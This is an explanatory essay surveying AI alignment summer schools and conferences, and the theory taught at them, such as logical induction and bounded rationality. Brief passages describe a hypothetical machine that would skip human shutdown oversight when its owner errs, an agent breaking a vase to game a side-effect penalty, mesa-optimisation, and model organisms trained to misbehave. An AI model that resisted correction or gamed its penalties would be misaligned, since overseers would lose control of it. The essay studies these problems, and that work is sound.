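Two months after the first school, the same association helped to run an AI Safety Camp in Prague, and many of the same people were involved in both. The commenter who mentioned university backing, and who seems to have been one of the organisers, compared the two events. The school resembled an ordinary academic summer school, with talks, coffee breaks and social events, but left little time for participants' own research. The camp had plenty of time for research but no talks by senior researchers, no university backing and no coffee breaks.

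Linsefors made the same distinction from the camp's side after its first edition, held in Gran Canaria in April 2018. Twenty-one people worked there in five teams for ten days, at a total cost of 11,572 euros. They had no teachers but could write to experienced advisers. Agent foundations was one of four subjects, and a team working on bounded rationality later received funding from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the FairBot paper.

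The camp was for people who already wanted to work on alignment. Its organisers thought persuading researchers in neighbouring fields was a very different project, and didn't think the two would mix well. The school was better suited to persuading those researchers, and in 2022 its organisers invited people from evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics. *prg.ai newsletter #25*, from a Prague AI network, advertised the school alongside others on computer vision and on teams of robots, so local machine learning students could have found it without reading an alignment forum.

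The organisers have kept roughly the same format of four days of lectures, smaller workshops, panels and informal discussion. The school is for researchers, doctoral students, people who work in machine learning outside universities, and talented students. It teaches approaches and frameworks more than the latest results, and the organisers assume that participants already understand current machine learning. That might put off a pure mathematician, but in late June 2025, when places were still free, Tomas Gavenciak wrote that the organisers particularly wanted newcomers with strong backgrounds in subjects including mathematics.

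### Learning what people want

One participant in the first school wrote up about 15 hours of talks soon afterwards. The participant says that the account is incomplete, that their memories were already fading, and that they may have misunderstood some of the material. But the account is detailed enough to show what the lecturers taught.

Filan's main subject was value learning, in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do. The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

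Filan urged caution because the methods were inefficient and the true reward might not be among the candidates the machine considers. It can also be unclear what counts as one action, as in a football match. Perhaps most seriously, the reward the machine infers depends heavily on what it assumes about human rationality. For example, someone who takes the slow road home may like the view or may not know about the fast road.

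The standard technique also does not account for people teaching. Someone demonstrating a knot ties it slowly, and a machine using the technique would conclude that they like tying knots slowly. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the machine play a game in which both receive the person's reward, so the person has a reason to act in a way that teaches the machine what the reward is.

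A related game concerns whether a machine will let people switch it off. Suppose the machine is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −5 to its owner, and it can't tell which. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 2.5. If it waits for an owner who can tell and will switch it off in the bad case, the expected value is half of 10, or 5, so the machine does better by not disabling the switch.

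This argument depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the right decision only 60% of the time, the machine goes ahead in 60% of the good cases and 40% of the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 5, or 2. A machine with this information would act without asking. Whether a machine accepts correction can therefore depend on assumptions about human error, which is a good reason to study bounded rationality at a school on alignment.

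### The same preferences, different beliefs

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, gave two talks on agent foundations. One was a survey of the problems of embedded agents. The other, "Probability is Real, and Value is Complex", was about a strange feature of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's axioms for decision theory.

Leonard Savage's axioms, which are better known, treat states of the world, consequences and acts as separate kinds of thing. States have probabilities, consequences have values, and an act determines which consequence follows in each state. Jeffrey and Bolker used only propositions, such as "It will rain", "I take an umbrella" and "I get wet", and each proposition has both a probability and a value. Its value is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities.

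This seems to suit an embedded agent, whose acts are facts about the world like any others. It also means the agent has credences about its own acts, which Levi thought a deliberating agent could not have.

The strange feature is that the same preferences fit more than one combination of probabilities and values. Take an agent facing two possible outcomes, one good and one bad:

| | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
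|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome, first description | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bad outcome, first description | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Good outcome, second description | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| Bad outcome, second description | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

Under the first description, the agent thinks the outcomes equally likely and cares about them equally. Under the second, it is fairly confident of the good outcome but would mind the bad one three times as much as it would enjoy the good one. Under both, the agent prefers the good outcome to not knowing which it will get, and not knowing to the bad outcome. The value of not knowing is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in both cases.

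The same result holds for a more complicated proposition, "either the bad outcome happens, or the good outcome happens and a fair coin lands heads", where the agent doesn't care about the coin itself. Under the first description, its value is (−0.5 + 0.25) / (0.5 + 0.25), which is −1/3. Under the second, it is (−0.5 + 0.25) / (0.25 + 0.375), which is −0.4. The numbers differ, but both lie between the value of the bad outcome and zero, so the proposition keeps its place in the ranking.

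The two descriptions rank all propositions in the same order, because a proposition with value v under the first has value v / (1 + v/2) under the second, which rises whenever v does. The good outcome can have any probability strictly between 0 and 1, not just 0.75, as long as the values change to match. If its probability is 0.99, for example, the good outcome is worth about 0.5 and the bad one −50. So in this example, we can't infer anything about how likely the agent thinks the good outcome is from its preferences alone.

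Savage's axioms avoid the problem by assuming that a prize can be worth the same in every state. We could then offer the agent a choice between a dollar if the good outcome happens and a dollar if a coin lands heads, and learn which it considers more likely. Jeffrey and Bolker did without this assumption, which is often false, for example when the prize is an umbrella and the states differ in whether it rains.

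The talk left several people confused, including the participant who wrote it up. At the end they asked Demski what it had meant, and especially about a "magic correlation" between probability and expected utility. The phrase probably refers to how the probabilities change. To get the second description, we multiply each probability by 1 + v/2, so the better a proposition is, the more its probability goes up. We have only described the same agent differently, so it hasn't changed its mind about anything, even though the change looks like wishful thinking.

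The participant seems to overstate the result in taking it as a challenge to designs for agents that learn by Bayesian updating. If the agent learns something new, we can update both descriptions in the usual way, and they will still agree about its preferences among the remaining possibilities. The result causes more trouble for someone who wants to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, though other evidence can help. If the agent tells us that it considers the two outcomes equally likely, and we trust the report, we can reject the second description.

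### The price of thinking

Daniel Braun lectured on how a rational agent should choose when thinking uses up resources. He had developed the theory with Pedro Ortega, who spoke on bounded rationality at the 2017 workshop in Cambridge.

Braun's agent starts with a prior policy, meaning the probabilities with which it would choose each option if it didn't think at all. One can picture this as habit. Thinking moves the agent away from the prior policy towards better options, but moving further costs more. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

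expected utility − (1/β) × D

Here D is the divergence of the new policy from the prior one. It is the sum, over all options, of each option's new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. D is zero if the agent keeps its prior policy. The number β measures how easily the agent can deliberate. When β is near zero, the agent can barely change its policy, and when β is very large, it can find the best option almost every time.

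Suppose there are two options, with utilities 1 and 0, and the prior policy picks each half the time. With β = 1, three possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Chance of the better option | Expected utility | Cost of thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't think | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Think a little | 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Always find the better option | 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

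The middle policy is the best available. Each additional percentage point of reliability adds the same amount of utility but carries a larger penalty than the one before. The agent should stop when the added utility equals the added penalty, which happens when the odds of choosing the better option are e^β to 1. The agent then picks the better option 50% of the time if β is 0, about 73% if β is 1, and about 99.3% if β is 5.

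Habits can still influence an agent that thinks well. If the prior policy picks the better option only 1% of the time, an agent with β = 5 chooses it about 60% of the time. Physicists know this trade-off from statistical mechanics, where β is inverse temperature, so it makes sense that the organisers later invited people from that field.

One weakness of the theory is that it measures the effort of a decision by how far the agent's choices move, rather than by how hard the problem is. Suppose you must say which of two numbers is prime. Going from a blind guess to certainty gives the same D whether the numbers have two digits or two thousand, although the second problem takes far more computation. We can lower β for the harder problem, but the theory has no rule for how much. The approach Joseph Halpern described in Cambridge, which penalizes an agent for its program's running time, handles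 this case more directly.

Braun's formula also makes Filan's warning about rationality more precise. If someone chooses the better of two options 73% of the time, they may have a utility difference of 1 between the options and a β of 1. Or they may care only a fifth as much, with a utility difference of 0.2, but think more carefully, with a β of 5. Both give odds of e to 1, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether the person has a strong preference or is thinking carefully. Similarly, in Demski's example we can't separate what the agent values from what it believes.

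Alignment researchers often assume that people choose as this formula describes, and call such people Boltzmann-rational. In another talk, Filan argued that people instead plan hierarchically. Someone arranging a holiday might pick a country first, then a town, then a hotel, and never compare whole holidays. A machine that modelled people's mistakes as Boltzmann-rational would misinterpret some of their choices, and so might infer the wrong preferences.

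Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind lectured on side effects. Penalising a machine for any difference between what happens and what would have happened if it had done nothing is an obvious way to prevent unnecessary damage, but it can also cause damage. Suppose the machine earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the machine, so the machine can reduce its penalty by breaking the vase after collecting the reward. Krakovna presented an alternative that penalises the machine for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be by default. It led to safe behaviour in small simulated worlds, including one with a conveyor belt. It remained unclear how to define the default in a complicated world and whether the method would work for a very capable AI.

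### How the programme changed

Agent foundations was prominent in 2018, when it was a named topic and also the source of the lectures on bounded rationality. This table counts the topics in each programme to show what happened afterwards. The narrow count includes theories of agency, bounded rationality and general alignment theory. The broad count adds multi-agent questions and the study of abstraction, which overlap with the game theory and abstraction in the call for the 2025 conference in Pittsburgh.

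| Year | Topics | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Value learning, agent foundations, bounded rationality, side effects | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 2024 | Overview of alignment, language models, evaluations, interpretability, alignment theory, complex and multi-agent systems | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 2025 | Four topics each in technical alignment, AI strategy and foundational frameworks | 3 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
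| 2026 | Arguments for AI risk, post-training, understanding AIs, representational alignment, complex systems | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These counts are rough, because a topic that took an hour counts the same as one that took a day, and because the 2018 list comes from one participant's account while the others come from announcements. Still, agent foundations fell from half the programme to nothing on the narrow count, and to between a third and two fifths on the broad count.

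The biggest change between 2018 and 2024 was the arrival of large language models. In 2018 the lecturers mostly discussed agents that didn't exist yet, or very simple ones in simulated worlds. By 2024 most of the programme was about language models. Topics included how developers train the models on human judgements of their answers, how to test their behaviour, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside them.

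Some of the older theory remains under the new headings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the training methods on the 2024 programme, developers commonly reward a model for answers people like and penalise it for moving away from its earlier behaviour. This is the formula from Braun's 2018 lecture, with the earlier model as the prior policy. Direct preference optimisation, also on the programme, starts from the solution to the same formula and uses it to train the model without a separate reward model.

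In 2025 the organisers gave theory more space again. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* (2025) divides the programme into three areas. The first, "foundational frameworks", covers theories of agency, bounded rationality, realistic models of goal-directed behaviour, and cooperation among many agents. The organisers wanted these to help explain what alignment means in settings with many AIs and people. The second area was technical work on current systems, including "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result. The third was strategy, which included governance, the economics of AI, and the risk that people gradually lose their influence as machines take over more of what they do.

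The 2026 announcement includes representational alignment but doesn't mention bounded rationality or decision theory. Representational alignment is the study of whether different capable systems come to represent the world in similar ways. One idea in this area, natural abstraction, is that the world is structured so that very different minds will tend to arrive at certain concepts. If that is true, a machine may well have a concept of a tree, or even of a person's wishes, that resembles ours, and it would be easier to tell it what we want. This is close to the embedded agent's problem of how to represent a world larger than itself.

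The sixth school also planned to revisit the older arguments for AI risk and ask how each had fared "against a decade of evidence". One of them concerns mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system with its own aims, which may differ from those its designers trained it for. Demski and Garrabrant had discussed this danger as part of subsystem alignment, and the school was now treating it as something researchers could check against real models. Another topic was post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. It covered reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can verify, and efforts to shape a model's character.

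The host's research interests may also have influenced the programme. Kulveit's group studies complex systems, and his own work includes hierarchical agency, the study of agents that consist of other agents, such as a company of people. The programmes for 2024, 2025 and 2026 all include multi-agent questions or complex systems. The 2026 topic extends to institutions and how to align a whole civilisation after very capable AI arrives. Some of this is agent foundations on a large scale, and some is closer to political theory.

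The organisers had good reasons for these changes. Students arriving in 2026 needed to understand how developers train and test AI, and there were only four days. But the 2018 theory lectures were hard enough that some of the audience had to ask what one of them meant, and a shorter treatment would probably confuse more people. Working through Demski's argument properly would have required a meeting devoted to the subject.

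## What happens at the Agent Foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon?

Agent foundations has had two dedicated conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The organisers offered 30 to 40 places at the first, from 3 to 7 March 2025, and about 35 at the second, scheduled for 2 to 6 March 2026.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and a LessWrong user called "windows" posted the first announcement, according to LessWrong's *External Events*. David Udell and Matthias Dellago joined them for the second, which Iliad published in December 2025. People applied through an online form, and the organisers didn't state their selection criteria in either announcement. Iliad planned to choose people for some later programmes by their estimated mathematical strength, according to Udell, but the organisers may not have used that criterion in Pittsburgh.

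The organisers planned talks, breakout sessions and other activities for the 2025 conference. Attendance was free and they promised lunch and dinner every day, but they could not help with travel or accommodation. They also invited people to propose talks and to submit papers by 17 February. The conference opened two weeks after that deadline, which was too little time to referee the papers as a journal would.

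Neither announcement lists the speakers. A reader of *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* asked whether the organisers would record the sessions, but no one answered in the thread. The planned topics are therefore much easier to find than the participants' conclusions.

The 2025 organisers suggested 17 topics, many under names that only readers of the alignment forums would know, such as "logical counterfactuals" and "ontological crises". They also told applicants to "never give in to acausal blackmail", a joke about threats that work through prediction rather than communication. The 2026 organisers suggested six topics and didn't include any jokes. "Infra-Bayesian learning theory" had become "learning theory", and "logical causality" had become "causality". The other topics were decision theory, bounded optimality, abstractions and world models, and logical induction. A mathematician from outside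 the field would have recognised most of the list, although logical induction still had its in-house name.

Iliad called the 2026 meeting the third in the series but did not describe the first. A commenter on the 2025 announcement said they had enjoyed "the 2023 conference", which was probably the first. Its location is unclear, so it can't be counted as academically hosted. It was not part of Iliad's Berkeley conference series, which began in 2024 and is numbered separately.

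### What did the university contribute?

The announcements place both conferences at Carnegie Mellon but do not name a department, laboratory or professor as host. In 2026, applicants sent their questions to Iliad. None of the announcers gave a Carnegie Mellon affiliation, though the identity of one, "windows", is unknown. On this evidence, the university may have provided little more than the rooms.

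Some people at Carnegie Mellon might have hosted such a meeting with enthusiasm. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer runs its Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote for the special issue of *Synthese*, was Conitzer's doctoral student and the lab's assistant director when Filan (2023) interviewed him. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) proposed a research agenda on the game theory of highly advanced AI agents, with cooperation as the aim. The topics for 2025 included game theory and the coordination problem that FairBot solves.

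There were possible hosts in other departments too. Mohseni, an assistant professor of philosophy, works on evolutionary game theory and AI safety. Simon DeDeo, who has posts at Carnegie Mellon and the Santa Fe Institute, was on the list of confirmed attendees for Iliad's Berkeley conference in August 2025, five months after the first Pittsburgh meeting. A copy of that list survives in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*. The research interests of these people don't show that any of them spoke in Pittsburgh or arranged the rooms. If one of them did host the conferences, the organisers missed an easy chance to tell other academics about it.

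### Prices for unproved mathematics

The 10^100th digit of π after the decimal point is fixed, and a short program would eventually find it, but no existing computer could finish running the program. A sensible person would give a credence of about 10% to the claim that this digit is a 7, since there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them.

Standard probability theory does not allow this answer, because it assigns probability 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every disprovable one. Arithmetic determines the digit, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner must already know it. Emmy, the embedded agent, has limited time and memory, so she needs some account of what to believe about mathematics she hasn't finished working out.

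Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, published a theory called logical induction with four colleagues in 2016. Two of them, Critch and Benson-Tilsen, had run the Berkeley seminar on provability the previous autumn. The theory treats a reasoner's credences as prices in an imaginary market. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for a ticket on each claim it is considering, and the ticket pays 1 dollar if the claim is true. Meanwhile, a slow, reliable process proves theorems one at a time and eventually proves everything that follows from the axioms.

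Traders buy and sell tickets at the reasoner's prices. The prices are good if no efficiently computable trader with limited losses can make unlimited gains. This is the whole definition, and each part of it is necessary:

- **Efficiently computable.** The trader must work out its orders for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader without this limit could calculate each digit before placing a bet, and no prices except 0 and 1 would be safe from it.
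- **Limited losses.** A trader with endless credit could double its stake after every loss until it won, and so make money at almost any price. The definition counts losses pessimistically. On each day it considers every way the open bets could turn out that the proofs so far haven't excluded.
- **Unlimited gains.** A trader may make some money. The reasoner fails only if there is no ceiling on what the trader can make.

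Suppose the reasoner considers a long series of distant digits and always sets a price of 15 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. A trader can sell these tickets at that price. If it never has more than 100 tickets outstanding, its open bets can never lose more than 85 dollars. After 10,000 tickets have settled, about 1,000 of them on sevens, the trader has taken in 1,500 dollars and paid out about 1,000. It can continue forever, so a reasoner that always sets the price at 15 cents fails the test. A reasoner that always sets it at 5 cents also fails, because a trader can buy the tickets instead.

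At 10 cents, neither strategy makes a profit. If some quick rule could identify which digits were sevens, a cleverer trader might still profit by using it, and the prices would then have to follow that rule. The digits of π appear to have no such pattern, so 10% is the right probability.

### How to find the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computer program can set prices that pass the test. The proof relies on the rule that a trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. If a trader would buy at 5 cents and sell at 15, there is a price in between at which it would do neither, and the reasoner can choose that price. If the trader would buy at every price, the reasoner charges a dollar, which is the most the ticket can pay, so the trader can't profit. With many claims at once, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

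The reasoner has to guard against every efficient trader, and there are infinitely many, so the program combines them into one imaginary firm. The firm puts a smaller and smaller fraction of its money behind each successive trader and stops any trader from losing more than its budget. AIXI uses shrinking weights for a similar reason. On day n the program looks for prices at which the firm can gain no more than 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total gains are then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to one dollar. Because the firm gets a fixed fraction of each trader's gains, its own gains would be unlimited if any trader's were, so no trader can make unlimited gains.

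A simplified market with two traders roughly shows how the reasoner learns. One trader thinks each ticket is worth 10 cents and the other thinks 30. Each places orders in proportion to its money and to the gap between its estimate and the price. If they start with equal money, their orders balance at a price of 20 cents. The second trader buys from the first and loses money on average. Once the first has nine times as much money as the second, the price has fallen to 12 cents. The better forecaster gains influence over the price by making money, so the reasoner doesn't need to know which trader is right.

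### What the theorem guarantees

If a reasoner passes the test, the price it gives each claim converges in the long run, and the final prices obey the ordinary laws of probability. Provable claims end up at a dollar, disprovable claims at zero, and claims that the axioms neither prove nor disprove strictly in between.

The reasoner can also price claims accurately before they are proved. If a program can quickly list a series of provable claims, one per day, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches a dollar as n grows, even if the proofs arrive far later. For a series of claims that each give a value for a more distant digit of π, the price on the day of listing approaches 10 cents if the digits are as patternless as they look.

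These are all statements about limits, and they barely constrain the prices on any given day. A trader can make only a finite amount in a finite time, and finite gains don't count against the reasoner. If we took a reasoner that passes the test and replaced its prices for the first billion days with nonsense, it would still pass. It might charge 99 cents throughout that time for the ticket on digit number 10^100. The theorem guarantees that prices across the series will eventually be close to 10 cents, but it doesn't give a date by which this will happen. This one ticket may never cost 10 cents. Its price is guaranteed only to end at a dollar or at nothing, once the digit is known.

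Soares and Fallenstein defended theoretical work by comparing it to Shannon's work on chess, but logical induction only partly fits that comparison. Like Shannon's search, the program that sets logical induction's prices, which serve as its credences, is far too slow to use. But Shannon's account identifies the best moves in every position, whereas logical induction does not identify the right price on any given day. To know whether a system's credences are sensible at a particular time, an engineer would need a stronger theorem that bounds how long bad prices can last.

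The theory handles self-reference surprisingly well. Suppose that each day the reasoner must price the claim "today's price for this claim is below 50 cents". Traders buy if the price is below 50 cents, because the claim is then true, and sell otherwise, because it is then false. Over time the price gets so close to 50 cents that the reasoner can't reliably tell whether it is below. An agent that can read its own source code needs beliefs about itself that stay coherent in cases like this.

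It helps less with the agent choosing between the five-dollar bill and the ten. Suppose the agent estimates what it would get from each bill using market prices, and traders bet on what happens if it takes the ten. Whenever it takes the five, those traders get their money back. A trader who insists that the ten is worth nothing therefore never loses money, so the agent may believe that trader and take the five forever. One remedy is for the agent to occasionally take the other bill at random, so that foolish traders lose money. This risks little when the choice is between banknotes, but it would be a bad way to find out whether to hand control to a more intelligent successor.

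Hájek's objection that a bet can change what the bettor does also applies to this theory when the claims are about what the reasoner itself will do. It doesn't affect the theory's main use, because an imaginary trader can't change a digit of π.

### Two neighbouring topics

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed, also starts from the fact that an agent's memory is limited. A standard Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything that might happen, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete, like a trader in the logical induction market that specialises in sevens and ignores everything else. The hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the act with the best worst-case expected result across the set. If all the agent knows is that the chance of a 7 is between 5% and 15%, it will buy a ticket for less than 5 cents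 or sell one for more than 15, and in between it will do neither. A logical inductor has to name one price, which represents its ignorance less accurately than a set of distributions does, but an infra-Bayesian agent may be very cautious if the set is large.

Logical induction also takes for granted the language in which the claims are written. Two reasoners that pass the test will eventually agree about every provable claim in arithmetic, but the theorem doesn't explain why they would use the same concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is an attempt to explain this. Researchers look for "natural latents", information that can be recovered from many different parts of a system and that accounts for what the parts have in common. For example, what makes a dog a dog can be learned from many different dogs. Adragna points out that any group of dogs within the collection also has something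 in common. Twenty dogs form over a million groups, so the theory needs to explain why an AI would learn "dog" and not a concept for one of those groups. *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026) proposes a model that distinguishes latent variables by which observations they contribute to. The aim is to explain why neural networks arrive at concepts that partly match one another's and ours.

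### Thirty-five places

Much of this takes hours to explain to a newcomer, which is a good reason to hold a small meeting for people who already know it. With 35 participants, someone who talked to seven people a day would meet all the others within the week. That pace would not be enough at the August 2026 conference in Berkeley, for which Iliad planned 150 to 200 places. A speaker in Pittsburgh could also reasonably expect the audience to know the material that had confused Demski's listeners in Prague, and could start with what was new.

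Gietelink Oldenziel had given a more general argument for small groups in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a dialogue with Nora Ammann and Matt MacDermott from November 2023. He thought much of science advances through "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build up very specific knowledge over many years and are hard to understand from outside, but that many who claim such expertise are frauds or mistaken. If outsiders can't follow the work, they can't tell a productive group from a useless one, and a week of private conversation doesn't help them. Recordings would have been an easy way to let them judge.

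The three also discussed how to bring in established academics. One of them thought this would take workshops, conferences and personal networks, because senior people would not respond to open applications. Another step was to convince these academics that a problem was interesting and that their own methods could solve it. Logical induction should interest them, since a probability theorist would recognise the betting argument at once and an analyst the fixed point. But the organisers advertised open applications for the Pittsburgh meetings on the forums, where most readers already knew about the subject, though they may also have sent private invitations.

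A professor who did see the 2025 notice would have had a little trouble justifying the trip, since there was no travel money and readers complained that the link to the conference website led back to the forum post. The literature wasn't much help either. mattmacdermott (2023) had hoped to write a comprehensive review with a list of open problems, but found it too hard and posted the unfinished summaries as *Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work*. The dialogue's participants knew of no introduction that looked respectable enough for an academic to base a research project on.

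Participants also disagreed with some of their readers about what kind of researchers the field should want. One participant was looking for people who cared about alignment, believed it needed theory, and accepted the importance of large language models. Another had seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency and lose sight of AI risk. A commenter replied that the field needed more people puzzling about agency for its own sake, as Shannon, Darwin and Faraday had explored their subjects before they had a theory. Someone else compared the work to climate science, where a researcher may hope to limit the damage from climate change but spends the day trying to understand the climate.

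This matters a great deal for a meeting with 35 places. A logician who finds logical induction beautiful but has no opinion about AI would fail the first participant's test and pass the commenter's. The commenter's view seems better suited to recruiting mathematicians, at least for a first visit, because few people care about a field's purpose before they have met anyone in it. The field was also short of people. An update to *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* describes the research programme that includes infra-Bayesianism as having more problems ready to work on than researchers to work on them.

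In a comment on the 2026 announcement, a local student interested in AI safety asked whether to apply. They doubted they had anything to contribute and wondered whether the organisers wanted "a more professional atmosphere". The reply encouraged them to apply but made no promises, since space was limited and everyone had to use the same form.

This was friendly and fair, but it didn't tell the student whether a beginner would fit in. The organisers had reason to be careful, because five beginners would have taken a seventh of the places. But a local student needed no flight or hotel, and a single week is most likely to change the plans of students. The conference also brought people who worked in the field to the university for a week. edwardf8, a student at Carnegie Mellon, said a different AI safety workshop, away from campus, was the first time they had talked to people who were really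 part of the field.

The organisers could have served both groups by opening one evening to the public. In 2015, the Cambridge organisers scheduled a tutorial and a public lecture and still left most of a week for the specialists. An hour-long talk on the digits of π would have suited a lecture hall at Carnegie Mellon, and the student could have attended without applying.

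## What have mathematics institutes offered since 2024?

A mathematics institute hosts visiting mathematicians for anything from a single lecture to a programme of several months. It advertises through channels that mathematicians follow, so it can reach people who would not have seen the forum announcements of the Pittsburgh conferences.

Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, gave a 45-minute talk titled "Math for AI Safety" at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge on 31 October 2024. His running example was Activated Random Walk, a model in which particles wander at random, fall asleep, and wake when another particle lands on them. He used it to illustrate what language models could and couldn't do in reasoning and coding, and suggested research that might help align later systems. His abstract doesn't mention agents or decisions.

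### Six weeks in Sydney

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute went much further a year later with a programme called Mathematical Science of AI Safety, which ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised it. Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies Murfet's branch of mathematics to AI safety, names the institute and Monash University as partners. The institute had already helped to sponsor a national forum on AI safety in 2024, according to its *Reflections on the inaugural Australian AI Safety Forum*.

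The organisers wanted to give willing mathematicians a clear way into AI safety, mainly by working out guiding questions with people at the forefront of AI development. They also made it easy for local mathematicians to take part. According to *AI Safety Focus Period at SMRI* (Meister, 2025), the university's mathematics school advertised the talks on its public news page, and anyone interested could email Williamson to join an online channel for discussions and outings.

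In *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, Meister (August 2025) named seven key participants. The programme's University of Sydney site lists five: Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI; Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism; Peter Bartlett of UC Berkeley; and Cole Wyeth and Vinayak Pathak of the University of Waterloo. Seventeen named people led sessions or answered questions. Nobody seems to have published an attendance figure, so it is unknown how many others attended or how many of them were new to the subject.

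The institute lists 30 sessions. On a generous count, 11 were on agent foundations, 12 were on the mathematics of machine learning, and seven were on other topics, such as cryptography and AI policy, or had no stated topic. The count is approximate because the list leaves out some of Wyeth's lectures. Wyeth, Hutter and Kosoy gave all 11 agent foundations sessions, and Kosoy gave seven of them. In one, Kosoy treated Newcomb's problem as one for a machine that learns from rewards, using sets of probability distributions, and said that this dissolves the confusion, "or at least reduces it".

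The programme was partly suited to newcomers. Wyeth started from the definition of his subject, and the institute put Hutter's lectures on YouTube, where outsiders could judge them. But many of the other talks were about singular learning theory, and Simon Pepin Lehalleur's introduction to it came on 9 December, when other speakers had been using it for three weeks and the programme had three days left.

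### Weighing every program

Wyeth's subject was Solomonoff induction, the forecasting half of AIXI. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a method for predicting any sequence of data, such as a string of 0s and 1s. Like AIXI, it considers every program that fits the data so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A 10-bit program therefore starts out 1,024 (2^10) times as likely as a 20-bit one.

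Each weight is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 1 in 1,024 for a particular 10-bit program and about 1 in a million for a particular 20-bit program. Troiani and Murfet (2026) point out in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that some programs read their code from the first tosses and then use later ones as random numbers. The method can therefore learn about dice as well as fixed patterns.

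Suppose the data so far are 0101010101 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 20-bit program prints 01 five times and then 1s forever. The odds that the next digit is 0 are 1,024 to 1, or about 99.9%. If the next digit is 1, the first program is ruled out and all later forecasts come from the second.

The method has a strong guarantee. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the sequence, and the forecaster always guesses the digit with more weight.

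1. The weights of all the programs add up to at most 1 at the start.
2. When the forecaster guesses wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that now drop out. After k mistakes, the remaining weight is at most 2^(−k).
3. The correct program never drops out, so the remaining weight is always at least 2^(−100).
4. So k can't be more than 100. The forecaster makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence goes on.

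Logical induction has no comparable limit on how long its prices can stay bad. But Solomonoff's limit doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen, so the hundredth could come after a billion correct guesses.

No computer can carry out the method behind this guarantee, because some programs run forever without printing another digit and there is no general way to tell which ones. Wyeth conceded that even a direct approximation is intractable, but suggested that increasingly powerful predictors, such as language models, may approach Solomonoff induction as a limit. Kosoy presented cruder measures of complexity that a computer can use efficiently. The number of mistakes still depends on how complex the sequence is by these measures.

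The weights also depend on the programming language. A program that takes 10 bits in one language may take 20 in another, while its rival goes from 20 to 10, which reverses the odds of 1,024 to 1. A program of fixed length can translate between the languages, so changing the language adds only a limited number of mistakes, but that number may be large. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts Solomonoff's advocates, who hope for a rigorous solution to the philosophical problem of induction, with the common Bayesian view that inductive reasoning is only ever justified relative to some starting assumptions. On that view, no starting point is universal, and the choice of language looks like one more assumption.

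Agent foundations researchers also worry that Solomonoff's forecaster, like AIXI, can't appear in any of the worlds it considers. If two such forecasters played a game, neither would include the other in its hypotheses.

Wyeth lectured on one remedy, the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether it is about to print a 1 and then do the opposite. In that case the oracle answers yes half the time at random, so the program prints a 1 half the time and no answer contradicts the facts. The logical inductor handles a similar puzzle by keeping its price very close to 50 cents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that, with such an oracle, a universal forecaster belongs to the class of things it can forecast, and agents of this kind can take one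 another into account. No real computer could be a reflective oracle, so the result is a model for embedded agents to approximate, like Shannon's description of ideal chess.

### Fit and complexity

Murfet's own research is in singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory applies to models, including neural networks, in which many different settings of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produce the same behaviour.

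Imagine a learner that spreads its credence over all possible settings and updates it as data come in. Two things decide how much credence a group of similar settings ends up with. One is how well they fit. After n data points, a setting with an average loss (error) of L keeps a weight proportional to e^(−nL). The other is how many settings fit that well. More data reveal finer differences between settings, so the share of settings that still pass shrinks roughly as n^(−λ). The number λ is the learning coefficient, and it is small when a solution still works after fairly large changes to the parameters. If we multiply the two factors and take the negative logarithm, we get a score for each solution, in which lower is better:

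n × loss + λ log n

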